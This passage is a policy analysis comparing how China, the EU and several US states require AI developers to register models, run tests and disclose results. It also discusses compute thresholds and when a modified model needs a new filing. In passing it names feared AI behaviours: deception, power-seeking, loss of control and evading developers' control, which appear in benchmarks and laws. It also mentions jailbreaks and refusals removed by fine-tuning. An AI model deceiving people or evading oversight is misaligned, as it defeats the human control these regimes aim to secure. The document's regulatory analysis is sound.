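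TC260's list of risks is broad and includes more than catastrophic ones. One is the danger that "individual countries" will cut off supplies of chips and software, which is plainly an objection to American export controls. TC260 would grade risks by how people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. A column in the Korean outlet OhmyNews describes a five-level scale and an appendix under which each agent would have its own identity, only the permissions it needs and a human who approves risky actions.

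All of this is still advice, and a provider that ignored the passages on deception would break no rule. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, described the contents as recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). But TC260 does turn its frameworks into standards. In January 2025 it published a plan for the standards it would draft to carry out version 1.0, and it could do the same for version 3.0. The committee finished GB/T 45654 before it released version 2.0, which may explain part of the gap between the two documents.

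### Two state-backed benchmarks

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has gone further towards actual tests. It released its AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 in February 2026. According to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, the new version adds a "frontier safety" category that covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT also added tests for agents and for particular industries, such as energy and finance.

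It is much less certain whether CAICT will run the frontier tests and publish the results. Its original 2024 benchmark already included topics such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". But ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* pointed out that the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact). In early 2026 CAICT published results for agents that run on phones and similar devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark.

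CAICT also publishes its results without naming the models. That probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it prevents outsiders from connecting a bad score with a particular product. The benchmark has no legal force of its own, and CAICT belongs to the industry ministry, while the CAC decides on filings.

In July 2026, the industry ministry's National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre began a second benchmark, which looks more like an automated version of the existing standard. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the centre was recruiting companies and experts to build it. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in Appendix A. The centre helped draft GB/T 45654, so the two lists are probably the same or very similar.

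This would still be an improvement for content testing. The centre plans to combine human review with automated stress tests and to include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. If many companies used the same questions, officials could also compare their scores, which is difficult when each company writes its own. But the centre intends to measure six qualities: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. A test for help with weapons might fit under content safety, but evidently it isn't a separate subject in the notice. At that stage the centre was only inviting participants, and the project placed no duties on providers.

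### Binding rules in preparation

In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, WG9. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team and other state bodies. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise one another's test results.

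The group cannot impose rules, but it can draft the standards that companies follow when they file. TC260's priorities for 2026, announced four days after that meeting, do not quite match Zhou's ambitions. They include the grading of AI applications, the safety of agents, protective filters and chatbots that imitate people, but not biological and chemical weapons or a general standard for testing dangerous capabilities.

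Binding rules seem closest for AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk. It requires developers to get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing an agent's improper actions, but it sets no pass mark, so compliance is difficult to check. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told reporters that it would be the first of its kind in the world.

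If the authorities adopt this standard, it would carry more legal weight than GB/T 45654, which is only recommended. It might also bring some loss-of-control testing into Chinese law before any rule on biological weapons. That order would make sense for a government that worries about what agents do in ordinary use. But a standard for agents would not necessarily apply to a chatbot that helps a user plan an attack but takes no action itself.

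Legal scholars have made the most far-reaching proposals. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has drafted a model AI law, updated it several times, and published ten proposed changes for version 4.0. One change addresses the "extreme safety risks" of foundation models, the large general models on which companies build their services. It would require developers to monitor and assess these risks and take technical measures against catastrophes that result from loss of control or cascading failures. Another change would extend the duties to AI agents.

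Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law, who published their own draft in 2024, now also call for a legal framework covering extreme risks. They want warning systems, emergency procedures, rules on who is accountable, and technical standards for the most advanced models. Neither group's text has legal force. But the two groups increasingly share members and ideas, and Concordia AI thinks a national law, if one comes, is now more likely to mention these risks.

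### How much companies publish

Few developers in China publish catastrophic-risk tests voluntarily. SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm, examined 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The firm could match a published safety result to a specific model in only 31 cases, The Indian Express reported in *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. For nine of those models, or 1.1 per cent of all releases, the result was available at or before launch.

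The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The remaining 13 fit neither group, presumably because the companies had published something the researchers could not count as a result for that specific model.

Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) gives more detail on the method. The sample had 741 models meant for products and 116 research models. The researchers recorded when each model appeared, its licence and whether people could download its weights. They then searched model cards, release notes and technical reports for test results. They counted a result only if it contained a number or a substantive finding about harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A statement that the company had trained or tested the model for safety did not count. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it carries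 out safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but this general description gives readers no score to check.

SemiAnalysis also didn't count a test of a main model as covering its other sizes and versions. This rule is sensible, since a smaller or retrained version can behave differently, but it lowers the percentage considerably. A company that releases a model in eight sizes and publishes a thorough test of only the largest gets credit for one release out of eight. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages, because the companies name and count their versions differently. It gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the 3.6 per cent is not evidence that Chinese companies publish less than American ones.

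The count covers only published results, and companies may have run other tests in private. They certainly ran some for their filings, so officials hold results the public has never seen. Most of those presumably concern the 31 content risks.

A narrower SemiAnalysis finding, more relevant to catastrophic risk, is that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model along with published tests of dangerous capabilities that covered cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. Developers may have run such tests without publishing them, but they can complete the written procedure in GB/T 45654 without running any.

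## What developers must file in the European Union and the United States

The European Union's public registry of AI systems covers software for sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications. It does not include the most capable general-purpose models, but the companies that make those models must by law test them for catastrophic risk. In the United States, individual states set developers' duties, which consist mostly of publishing documents.

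### The EU database of high-risk systems

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make a system "high-risk", including hiring, credit scoring and border control. Article 49 requires providers of these systems to "register themselves and their system" before release. This is the current wording in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with this year's amendments marked.

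Public authorities that use these systems must also register. For example, a city that buys software to decide who receives housing benefit would select its supplier's system in the database and record its own use.

A provider must register a system that serves a listed use even if it concludes that the system is not high-risk, for instance because the system only performs a narrow clerical task. Otherwise, a company could avoid the database by deciding that its system wasn't high-risk, and officials might never find out. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the AI Act, kept this duty but cut two items from the registration form. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the provider must still write down its assessment before release, and national authorities may ask to see it.

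The EU database has a secure, non-public section for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control. Its entries contain less information, and only the European Commission (the EU's executive) and certain national authorities can view them. Member states register systems for critical infrastructure nationally, not in the EU database.

The registry entry contains no test results. The provider normally checks its own system against the AI Act's requirements, keeps the technical documentation, and signs a declaration of conformity, which it must show authorities on request. An outside body must assess some biometric systems and AI inside certain regulated products, and it can refuse a certificate. This outside assessment is the closest thing to a licence in the Act, but it does little to address the risks of biological weapons or loss of control.

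The Omnibus postponed the rules that define high-risk systems, and most of the requirements for them, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Omnibus did not expressly postpone the registration requirement in Article 49, which is in a later part of the same chapter, so that requirement takes effect on the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. In practice, there can be little to register before December 2027, because the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until then.

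The database will probably fill slowly even after that, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are exempt until their design changes significantly. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The EU database is organised by use, so a chatbot does not need an entry merely because it is powerful. If a company builds a hiring tool on a leading model, it registers the tool but not the model. This kind of registry can be quite good for finding biased hiring software, but, like China's filing, it can easily miss a model with dangerous abilities.

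### Notifying the Commission of a model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models that can perform many kinds of tasks and that companies build into their products. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that is specific to the most advanced models, could seriously affect the EU market, public health, safety or society, and could spread widely. This category includes catastrophic risk but is broader.

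Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will. A model meets the condition mainly by having "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above a certain amount of training compute.

The deadline therefore does not depend on the release date. A company that plans a training run large enough to cross the compute threshold may have to notify the Commission before the run is finished, and perhaps months before the model is available to buy. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, which could be little more than a calculation for a model that crosses the compute threshold. It does not include test results, which may not exist at that stage.

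If the Commission learns of a model that its developer has not reported, it can still designate the model as one with systemic risk. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of such models, which is the closest thing the EU has to a model registry. But a developer can start selling a model before it is on the list and, unlike a developer filing in China, does not have to wait for officials to reply.

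### The duty to test, and the voluntary code

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce the risks. The Act doesn't prescribe a particular test or pass mark, and it doesn't require providers to submit their results before release. They must document the results and hand them over if the AI Office, the European Commission's department for AI, requests them.

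These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models released earlier have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to enforce the duties by requesting information, obtaining access to models and recalling models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The *Code of Practice* (2025) supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts appointed by the Commission, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, spent nine months drafting its safety and security chapter. Signing is voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the chapter's signatories and that Meta declined to sign.

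Signing the voluntary Code does not prove that a company complies with the Act. According to the Omnibus, codes of this kind have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. A company that refuses to sign must still satisfy Article 55 by other adequate means and show the Commission how. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines that suggest a "gap analysis" comparing the company's measures with those in a code, so a company that doesn't sign will probably still measure itself against the Code. Under the same guidelines, companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

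| | The AI Act (binding) | The Code (for signatories) |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Within two weeks of meeting the condition | The same |
| Risk policy | No set document | A framework, complete at least two weeks before release |
| Testing | State-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing | Tests for four named risks, usually with outside evaluators as well |
| Test results | Documented, and supplied on request | Sent to the AI Office in a Model Report, by release or shortly after |
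| Publication | The Commission's list of models | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce the risk |

The four risks are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. China's GB/T 45654 does not cover the first three.

### The Safety and Security Model Report

A signatory sends the AI Office two main documents. The first, its Safety and Security Framework, covers the company as a whole. It describes when the company will test its models, the risk levels it has defined, and the protections it would need at each level. The company must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far.

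The company must complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. Officials should therefore have this general policy at least about a week before release.

The second document, the Model Report, covers the model itself. It contains:

- a description of the model, its versions and its intended behaviour, including the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything)
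- the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with the tasks, the scoring and the elicitation methods
- the safety and security measures, and the limitations of the safety measures
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or an explanation of why the company used none
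- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months

This is far more than any other Western regime requires, and nearly what a regulator would need to judge a catastrophic risk. The company must compare the risk when its safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full ability.

The report must also contain at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random selection prevents the company from choosing only flattering examples, and the samples let officials check whether the scoring seems sensible. But five samples are unlikely to reveal rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every hundred attempts, there is a 95 per cent chance that none of the five will show it (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95). The AI Office can ask for more samples, and presumably should for the most serious risks.

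The *Code of Practice* requires a company to finish its full risk assessment before release, but the company only has to give the AI Office access to the report "by the time" it places the model on the market. The company may send the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it provides an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the company decided to go ahead with the release and describe any material changes in the wider risks, but it doesn't have to include the test results.

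If a company used the whole extension, the AI Office would receive the full results three weeks after the model's release, leaving public holidays aside. By then, millions of people might have used the model, and thousands might have copied its weights if the company had released them. The deadline gives officials some assurance that the company has done its tests, but it doesn't ensure that they can read the results before the model is widely used.

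Under the Code, the Model Report amounts to a very detailed notification, not a licence application, so officials could not veto a release even if they received the report early. The company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies them, and decides whether to release. The Commission can intervene under the Act, and its powers include recall, but it would normally act only after release.

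A signatory also has fewer obligations if it can show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model that meets the Code's criteria. It does not have to use an outside evaluator or publish a summary of the Model Report, but it must justify the comparison in the report. This is sensible for small updates, since repeating every test would waste time that evaluators could spend on something riskier. The danger, as with premarket notification for American medical devices, is a long chain of models that each differ only slightly from the last, and the AI Office will need to watch for this.

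The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would weaken their safeguards. Some of this secrecy is clearly justified, because a full description of how a model was tested for biological weapons risks could be dangerous, as could a list of ways around a filter. But the wording leaves a company considerable room to decide that no summary is necessary.

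The experts who drafted the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, so the AI Office should have a manageable number of reports to read. They were less confident about the staff who would read them, and wanted the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and bring its recruitment and pay for technical staff closer to those of the UK's AI Security Institute.

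### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of compute and places heavier duties on those with high revenues. It requires three kinds of document, two of them public, but does not create a registry.

The first is the "frontier AI framework", which a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" on its website. The framework explains how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, works with third parties, and protects its model weights from theft. Under the law, these risks include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement, and evading its developer's control.

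The second is a transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses, and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all this in the "system card" or "model card" that leading companies often publish at launch.

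The third document is a confidential summary of any assessment a large developer makes of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. The developer sends it to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. This duty covers even models that the public may never see. California has gone somewhat further here than McKernon and colleagues proposed, at least for companies that carry out the assessments.

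SB 53 does not prescribe any test, so a developer's obligations depend largely on what it has promised in its framework. Kodama and Chen stress that these commitments are legally binding and that a developer can be fined for breaking them. This is an improvement on voluntary promises, which a company can drop when they become inconvenient.

Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. A developer that runs only nine of the ten tests it promised for biological risk has broken the law, even though another can comply by promising and running just three. Lawyers will therefore tend to prefer a shorter list. Publication counters this to some extent, because journalists, customers and researchers can compare the frameworks and point out the weak ones. But they can only compare what developers have written, and developers may redact trade secrets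 and material that affects public safety or security.

The release report also contains much less detail than the EU's Model Report. A summary might state that testers found the model gave no significant help with biological weapons, without including the tasks, scores or any sample answers. Readers would find it hard to tell whether the testing was thorough.

SB 53's defenders regard it as unfinished. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents the law as a way to protect the public now without entrenching rules that may turn out to be bad. The law is supposed to produce evidence for better rules later by letting companies design their own precautions and giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The report also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, and it treats the frameworks'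 level of detail as a question the state still has to settle.

John Bailey makes a similar case in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. He considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Rules that name particular tests probably would fall behind, since a test can become too easy within a year. His argument is weaker against requiring developers to test for named dangers and show officials the results, which is roughly what Article 55 and the Code do without fixing the tests in law.

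### New York and Illinois

New York is the only one of the three American states with a real registry. In November 2026 it opened an online portal where large frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January 2027, the day the state's RAISE Act comes into force. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports that New York may take action against companies that fail to register, although a spokesperson declined to explain how this would work.

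Registration is by company, so OpenAI will presumably register once, however many models it releases. Officials will therefore have to learn which models are on the market from the documents that developers publish under the rest of the Act. These documents, much like California's, are a safety framework on the developer's website and public transparency reports for its models. According to Kodama and Chen, the New York framework has to be more detailed.

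A new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, or DIGIT, will implement the law and oversee the large developers. A research centre at Binghamton University is to evaluate advanced AI systems independently and work with DIGIT to review the companies' frameworks. The centre has 55 million dollars in donations and capital.

This could be more important than the portal, because an office with its own testers can find out whether a model is dangerous, as well as what companies intend to do. The centre's value for catastrophic risk will depend heavily on whether it can test models before release, using versions that don't refuse requests. If it can only test the public product after launch, it will mostly be testing safeguards, as Chinese officials seem to do.

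Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its duties resemble those in California and New York, but it adds independent audits of developers' safety compliance, starting in 2028. An auditor can discover that a company skipped a promised test, which a reader of the published documents could easily miss. But a compliance audit does not necessarily show whether the promised tests were good.

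A developer that operates in all three states will probably write one framework that meets the strictest requirements and publish it everywhere. The state laws may therefore have more effect together than any one would alone. None of the three requires the state to approve a model before release.

### The regimes compared

The table sets these duties beside China's generative AI filing. "Results" means the results of the developer's own tests.

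| Regime | Subject of the entry or document | Is testing required? | When the authority gets the results | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China: generative AI filing | A service and its provider | Yes, mainly for content | Before launch; officials also try the product | Name and filing number, not the results |
| EU: high-risk database | A provider and its system; public bodies' use of it | Yes, against the Act's requirements for the system | On request | Most entries, without the results |
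| EU: Articles 52 and 55 | A model with systemic risk | Yes, for systemic risks | On request | The Commission's list of models |
| EU: Code of Practice | A company's framework; a report on each model | Yes, for four named risks | By release, or up to 15 business days later | Summaries, where necessary |
| California: SB 53 | A company's framework; a report on each new model | As the company's framework provides | In a published summary, at or before release; quarterly for internal use | The framework and release report |
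| New York: RAISE Act | A company, in the registry; its framework and model reports | Largely as in California | In public transparency reports | The framework and model reports |
| Illinois: SB 315 | A company's framework and reports | Largely as in California, with audits from 2028 | Largely as in California | Largely as in California |

Only the Chinese authorities routinely have detailed test results before a product reaches the public, and those results are mostly about content. The EU's rules produce the right kind of evidence about the right models, but officials may not receive it until the day of release or later. The American states receive less detail than either, and New York's registry, the only one of the three, lists companies rather than models.

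The gap in the EU would be fairly easy to close. Signatories already have to run the tests and write the report, so the main changes would be to set an earlier deadline, perhaps 20 business days before release, and end the extension for test results. Companies would object that a month's delay is expensive in a fast-moving market, and that they often change a model in the last weeks before release. The second objection is more serious, because officials might spend the month reading about a version the company no longer intended to sell. The safety chapter's drafters recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, so 2027 would be a natural time to consider the change.

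## Which models must be registered, and when a changed model needs a new entry

An earlier deadline for test results would help only with the models the law covers. Existing laws identify those models by a service's public reach, the computing power used in training, or the developer's revenue. A model's measured ability would be a better guide to its danger, but it is harder to use because someone has to test the model before anyone knows whether the law requires testing.

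| Trigger | Where it appears | What it catches | What it misses | How a provider could stay under it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reach | China's filing | Popular services, however weak the model | Strong models that only employees use | Keep the model in-house |
| Training compute | EU and US state laws | Very large general models | Small specialist models and efficient new ones | Stop training just short of the line |
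| Revenue | California's heavier duties | Companies that can afford thorough testing | Laboratories that live on investors' money | Release before sales grow |
| Measured capability | The 2024 registry proposal; in part, China's draft export rules | Dangerous models of any size | Abilities that nobody looked for | Test badly, or not at all |

### Training compute

Developers measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP measures total work, while FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. McKernon and colleagues warn that the abbreviations for the two are easy to confuse.

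For language models, a common rule of thumb is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or word fragments the model learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

Take Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and McKernon and colleagues cite an estimate of 16 trillion training tokens:

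6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but about two-fifths of the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's SB 53. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

Kodama and Chen explain that a company with a model above the EU threshold must meet the AI Act's safety requirements unless the AI Office grants a waiver. California's law covers a developer once it begins training a model of the required size.

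According to ChinaTalk (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese models have used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and none released by 20 October 2026 had reached 10²⁶. The EU's rules therefore cover the largest models if their developers offer them in Europe, while California's threshold covers none.

Compute is a convenient trigger because it is fairly easy to calculate from the hardware and the training time. But any fixed threshold goes out of date. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. At that pace, a developer in September 2026 could match a 10²⁶ FLOP model from two years earlier with only 1.3 to 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The newer model would be far below California's threshold and barely above Europe's.

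The formula also gives low figures for "mixture of experts" models because it counts only active parameters, and these models use only a small part of the network for each token. 快科技's *全国产算力跑通！零NVIDIA含量* (2026) reports that LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active at a time. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, Meituan would have to train it on nearly 350 trillion tokens, about 22 times the number used for Llama.

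A developer can also improve a model without adding much training compute, for example by letting it reason longer before it answers.

### Revenue and public reach

California's heavier duties apply to developers that meet the compute threshold and had more than 500 million dollars in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. This reasonably spares small companies the cost of paperwork, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A well-funded laboratory could train a very capable model, give away the weights and earn almost nothing. Also, because the rule uses the previous year's revenue, a company whose sales rise sharply in January is exempt from the heavier duties until the following January, even if it releases its most powerful model in between.

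Sabio (2026), in *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, points out that China's rules also cover companies that supply a model through an API, a connection that lets other software use it. A developer can therefore avoid the reach trigger only by restricting the model to its own staff, not by leaving the chatbot to its customers.

### Measured capability and the 2024 thresholds

McKernon and colleagues wanted to rely on capability tests eventually, but thought the tests of 2024 inadequate. They therefore suggested that a developer should register a model that meets any one of these conditions:

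- at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute
- at least 10¹⁴ training tokens
- at least 10¹² active parameters
- at least 10²³ FLOP, if the developer trained it mainly on data about a high-risk field, or if someone has shown that it makes work in that field easier for newcomers

The high-risk fields include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous replication. The thresholds were deliberately set above the models then in use, and the first three now look rather high. LongCat-2.0 has less than 5 per cent of the required number of active parameters.

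The last condition is much more useful for catastrophic risk. A model with 8 billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after training on about 2.1 trillion tokens, so this condition could cover a fairly small biology model that all the others would miss. It also covers a general model if tests show that the model helps beginners with weapons. But if a developer runs no such tests, there is no result to show that the condition applies, and the developer has no reason to start testing if a bad result would bring it under the law.

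Developers could be required to run a short set of capability tests on any model above a low compute threshold, with an even lower threshold for specialist models. The results could then determine who has to submit a full filing. Some harmless models would be tested too, but the extra burden seems modest. Developers might test carelessly to keep their scores down, so officials would need some way to check the tests.

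### China's export registration

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and its science ministry created another kind of registration, for exported technology. Their announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), contains a registration duty that took effect the same day and a draft list of technologies that may later need an export licence or be banned from export.

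The duty already in force applies to 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. An exporter must register on the ministry's online platform before it does any of the following:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad
- licenses technology in China for use abroad
- lets a foreign party become the owner or actual controller of technology in China
- does anything else the ministry later specifies

The entry covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its purpose, and the expected value, but the ministry's list doesn't include safety tests. The ministry told reporters that companies must judge for themselves whether they have to register (IT之家, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026). The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses that this registration is not an export licence, and that having to register a technology doesn't mean it is already on the restricted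 list (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026).

The draft catalogue would require a licence to export the core technology of certain large models, including their weights, important checkpoints and source code. A model would qualify if it meets any of three tests:

- It took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its ability has reached a "globally leading level" (能力达到全球领先水平).

ChinaTalk explains that a note to the draft defines this last phrase as a place in the global top ten. The ranking must come from public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations in China or abroad, or from large industrial platforms. It may be for overall performance, specialised abilities, number of calls worldwide, safety performance, training efficiency or other qualities. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) adds that the relevant ranking is the one at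 the time of export.

This trigger only partly measures capability, since a cheap model can rank highly by number of calls without being especially capable. LongCat-2.0 is too small for the 2-trillion test, but 快科技 reported that it reached the top three by total calls on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many models. If OpenRouter counts as a large industrial platform and the model still held that place, Meituan would need a licence to export its weights. A month later, the same model could fall outside the rule without being any less dangerous, because ten competitors had become more popular.

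The size test has more immediate effect. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, and The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba plans models of 5 to 10 trillion. ChinaTalk considers total size a much better guide to China's leading models than compute, though developers could keep models just under the limit. McKernon and colleagues prefer to count active parameters, because smaller models that use their whole network can outperform much larger sparse ones. Their proposed registry would record both numbers, which seems sensible.

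The draft would also ban the export of models that provide services after training on China's "core data", and require a licence for those trained on "important data", which the Cyberspace Administration of China broadly defines as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. The Straits Times describes the important-data and size conditions as a single test, but Akin and Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat them as separate. Under their reading, a small model could need a licence because of its data alone.

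The exceptions are wide. The draft excludes models that are already open, and Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that developers who publish their models in future could get automatic licences. In the ministry's view, letting foreign customers use a restricted model through an API, an app or a website would not be an export, but installing the model on servers abroad would be. A model could therefore have millions of foreign users without appearing in the export register.

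These exceptions are still proposals. The comment period ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue changes as a draft on 3 December. It is unclear whether a company that publishes weights in the meantime must register first. ChinaTalk notes that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may be aimed at open releases.

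The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk thinks the rules on large models mainly protect intellectual property. The exceptions seem to support this, because they give automatic licences to models that anyone in the world can download and alter, which a government worried mostly about weapons would be unlikely to do.

### When a changed model counts as new

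Developers rarely leave a model alone after its first release. Some changes alter the weights:

- *Fine-tuning* trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. It uses little compute but can change behaviour greatly, and developers used a form of it to turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT.
- *Merging* combines the weights of several models into one, for instance by averaging them, and needs almost no further training.

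A developer can make a model considerably more capable without changing its weights, by giving it new tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, or by letting it use more computing time on each answer. Neither change adds to the model's training compute.

Requiring a full new entry for every change would soon overwhelm a registry. GPT-3 began as eight models of 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and McKernon and colleagues counted at least fifty under that name by 2024. They propose letting a developer register a family of models, with full details only for the most capable ones. A new version would need a full submission if it exceeded the previous best by 20 per cent in size, compute, training data or the results of a dangerous-capability test. Otherwise the developer would report only its name. The developer would have to register a new family for any version released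 more than two years after the first registration.

The 20 per cent rule has a loophole. If a developer compares each version with the one before, it can double the original compute through four 19 per cent increases (1.19⁴ ≈ 2.0) without ever submitting a full entry. Officials could close the loophole by requiring developers to compare each version with the last one that had a full entry. To discourage developers from putting unrelated models in one family, the paper proposes that every member meet the strictest requirements that apply to any of them.

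The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a rough test for companies that modify someone else's general-purpose model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original is a model with systemic risk and the company can't find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP.

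In China, whether a company needs a full filing or only a lighter registration depends on who runs the model and whether the company has changed it. According to Sabio, a company needs the full filing if it fine-tunes a model's weights, merges models or runs an open-weight model itself. Registration is usually enough if the company adds its own prompts to a filed model. It is often enough if the company looks up documents for the model to use in its answers, depending on the design and the local office. Sabio's firm sells help with these filings, so it may read the rules broadly. The legal guide on Mondaq is less strict and mentions only substantial retraining.

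Suppose that a small company downloads Llama 3.1 405B, fine-tunes it on 2 billion tokens of chemistry papers, and offers it to the public as a study assistant in both Europe and China. The fine-tuning takes about 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.9 × 10²¹

The European threshold is a third of Llama's original compute, or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company's fine-tuning used roughly 2,700 times less, and it would have to train on more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Meta therefore remains the provider of the model, and the company doesn't have to notify the Commission of a new one. In China, the company needs the full filing, and would need it even without the fine-tuning, because it runs an open-weight model itself.

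A change to a model is more likely to trigger a new filing under the Chinese rule, but that filing will mostly examine the content of the assistant's answers. The European rule would lead to tests for chemical-weapons capabilities if it applied, but it rarely will, because few companies can afford a third of the compute used to train a leading model. If the fine-tuning removed the model's refusals and made it better at planning syntheses, neither procedure would necessarily reveal this.

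A better rule would depend on the kind of change as well as its size. Fine-tuning on biology, chemistry or hacking data should prompt a new review however little compute it uses, and so should removing safeguards or adding powerful tools. A new interface or a correction to the model's French does not need one. The entry should also name the exact checkpoint tested, along with its tools and reasoning limits, so that officials can tell when a test result no longer applies to the product.

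### Before training, internal use or release

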